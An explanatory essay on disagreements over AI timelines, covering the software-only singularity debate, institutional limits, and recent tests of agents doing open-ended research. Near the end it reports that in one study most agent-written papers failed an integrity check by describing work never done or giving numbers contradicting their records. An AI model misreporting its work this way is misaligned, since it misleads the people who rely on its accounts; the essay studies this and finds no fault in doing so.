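Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Erdil says the main difference with Kokotajlo is belief in a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed stock of computers more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%, so they disagree about the path AI will take.

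A moderate difference in this one probability can produce a large difference in medians. Suppose that two forecasters agree completely about what happens without an explosion, and one gives an explosion before 2030 a 20% chance while the other gives it 55%. The second forecaster's median falls before 2030. The first forecaster's median falls where the dates for a world without an explosion reach 37.5%, because

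0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5

That could easily be 2040. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

Erdil isn't sceptical about the near future either, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the gaming platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil has also taken recent evidence into account. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil expected it to take about another 30 years to fully automate remote work, meaning "literally everything" that people can do remotely. Erdil's date now seems to be about 15 years earlier, though the milestones may not be identical.

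### Kapoor and colleagues on institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change in society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so someone has to find out whether drug testing can become faster too.

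Like Erdil, Narayanan makes a claim about the path, but about a later part of it. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he claims that adapting to a new technology takes decades, and that adapting to AI has not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents early. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and strict speed limits on its progress. One side could be right that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and the other that most hospitals look much the same in 2032. They would still disagree about whether hospitals' slow adaptation would hold back an AI that capable.

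Kapoor and colleagues also claim that there is now a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the formula, that means open-ended work has a much shorter present horizon and a slower pace than METR's chart shows.

### What opponents agreed on in 2025

In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of the *AI 2027* team and by Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* had argued that change would be gradual. The statement says that participants in a workshop that July spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

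Both sides thought that AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also expected that the world of early 2029 would look basically like the world of 2025, and that AI would not yet discover new science independently. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 make this last shared forecast look too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science.

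Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed sharply with three *AI 2027* authors about later years. The three gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches top humans at virtually everything people can do, while being faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it anytime soon, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They thought AI could become that capable only through long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it improves. *AI 2027* predicted rapid acceleration once AI automated AI research.

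This is good evidence that people can share a view of the present and near future but give dates decades apart. Epoch AI reported something similar among its own researchers, who worked on the same team but had timelines for major milestones that differed by factors of two or three. Weeks of discussion also hardly narrowed the gap in the 2024 study of paired forecasters, though that study was about the risk of catastrophe rather than timelines.

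The formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose one person forecasts 2027 and another 2040, and they disagree only about the present level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, their estimates of today's horizon would have to differ by a factor of about ten trillion. With a doubling time of a year, the factor would be about 8,000. Nobody who has tested a current model disagrees with another tester by even the smaller factor.

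Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, gives an example of two readers with the same facts. One extends METR's curve and expects AI to complete month-long tasks by 2030. The other notes that the curve shows 50% success on isolated software problems and concludes that it provides little evidence about AI in general. Based on the table above, the objection to the success rate would change the forecast by about two years. The objection to using isolated software problems could change it by much more.

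### Does skill on verifiable tasks carry over?

The joint statement left one dispute about the present open. Everyone accepted that AI does better on benchmarks than in real work, but they disagreed about how much better. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes the central question as how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Developers find it harder to train models for work like deciding what to research next, because nobody can define a good choice exactly or find out quickly whether it worked.

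If skill at verifiable work carries over fully to open-ended work after a delay, both have the same doubling time, and the delay is 18 months for a 33-fold gap, as before. If it carries over only partly, the gap keeps growing. With doubling times of 3.6 months for verifiable work and 12 months for open-ended work, the gap grows about fivefold every year, and the horizon for open-ended work takes a decade to grow a thousandfold. So people who seem to disagree about 2035 may really be disagreeing about how quickly agents have improved at open-ended work since 2025.

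The answer also affects the chance of an explosion. Suppose that AI takes over a share s of the work in AI research and does it instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then speeds up by at most

1/(1 − s)

With s at 70%, the limit is 3.3 times, and with s at 95% it is 20 times. The joint statement accepts this reasoning for the period before strong AGI, when something else will hold research back each time AI automates part of it. A feedback loop can compress a decade of research into months only if AI does nearly all of the work, including the parts that no program can score. If people knew whether agents were close to doing those parts, Erdil's 10–20% and Kokotajlo's 50% would probably move closer together.

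The most direct evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which took its research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

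The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human authors, then dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways.

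Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had also spent months on their questions. A good human researcher given six days might have done badly too, but the study didn't include that comparison. However, the AI stopped with half its budget left, which a human probably would not have done.

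Patel could reply that AI companies need methods that improve a measurable result, not conference papers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to that. They asked agents to find a training method that worked as well as a recently published one, which the models had never seen. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. A program can measure this improvement, so the difficulty of grading can't explain the result. The result counts against Patel's claim that patient search is most of what AI research needs. But the test covered only one method, which was probably hard to match because researchers publish the ideas that worked.

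*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports problems in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and listed the conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. This standard is strict, because a paper that misses one condition counts the same as a useless one. More worryingly, 114 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

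These results are hard to reconcile with the view that agents are about to replace researchers, but they don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. A researcher there can choose the question, notice dead ends and leave the engineering to agents, which did all the engineering in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. By the formula above, AI must take over at least 41% of the work to make research 1.7 times as fast, and it could do that while failing every test of independent research. Rapid progress at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that AI can do the rest.

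Each of these tests gives results for only one moment, so none shows how fast agents are improving at open-ended work. METR's evaluation-design task does allow a comparison over time, and models improved on it within about a year, but it gives no doubling time.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. If the original authors start to accept agents' papers, Erdil will have a reason to give an explosion a higher probability. Kapoor and colleagues will lose much of their evidence for a chasm, though they could still expect institutions to slow AI's effects. If the scores stay at one or two out of six while time horizons double several more times, the AI Futures Project will find it hard to defend a date in 2027.
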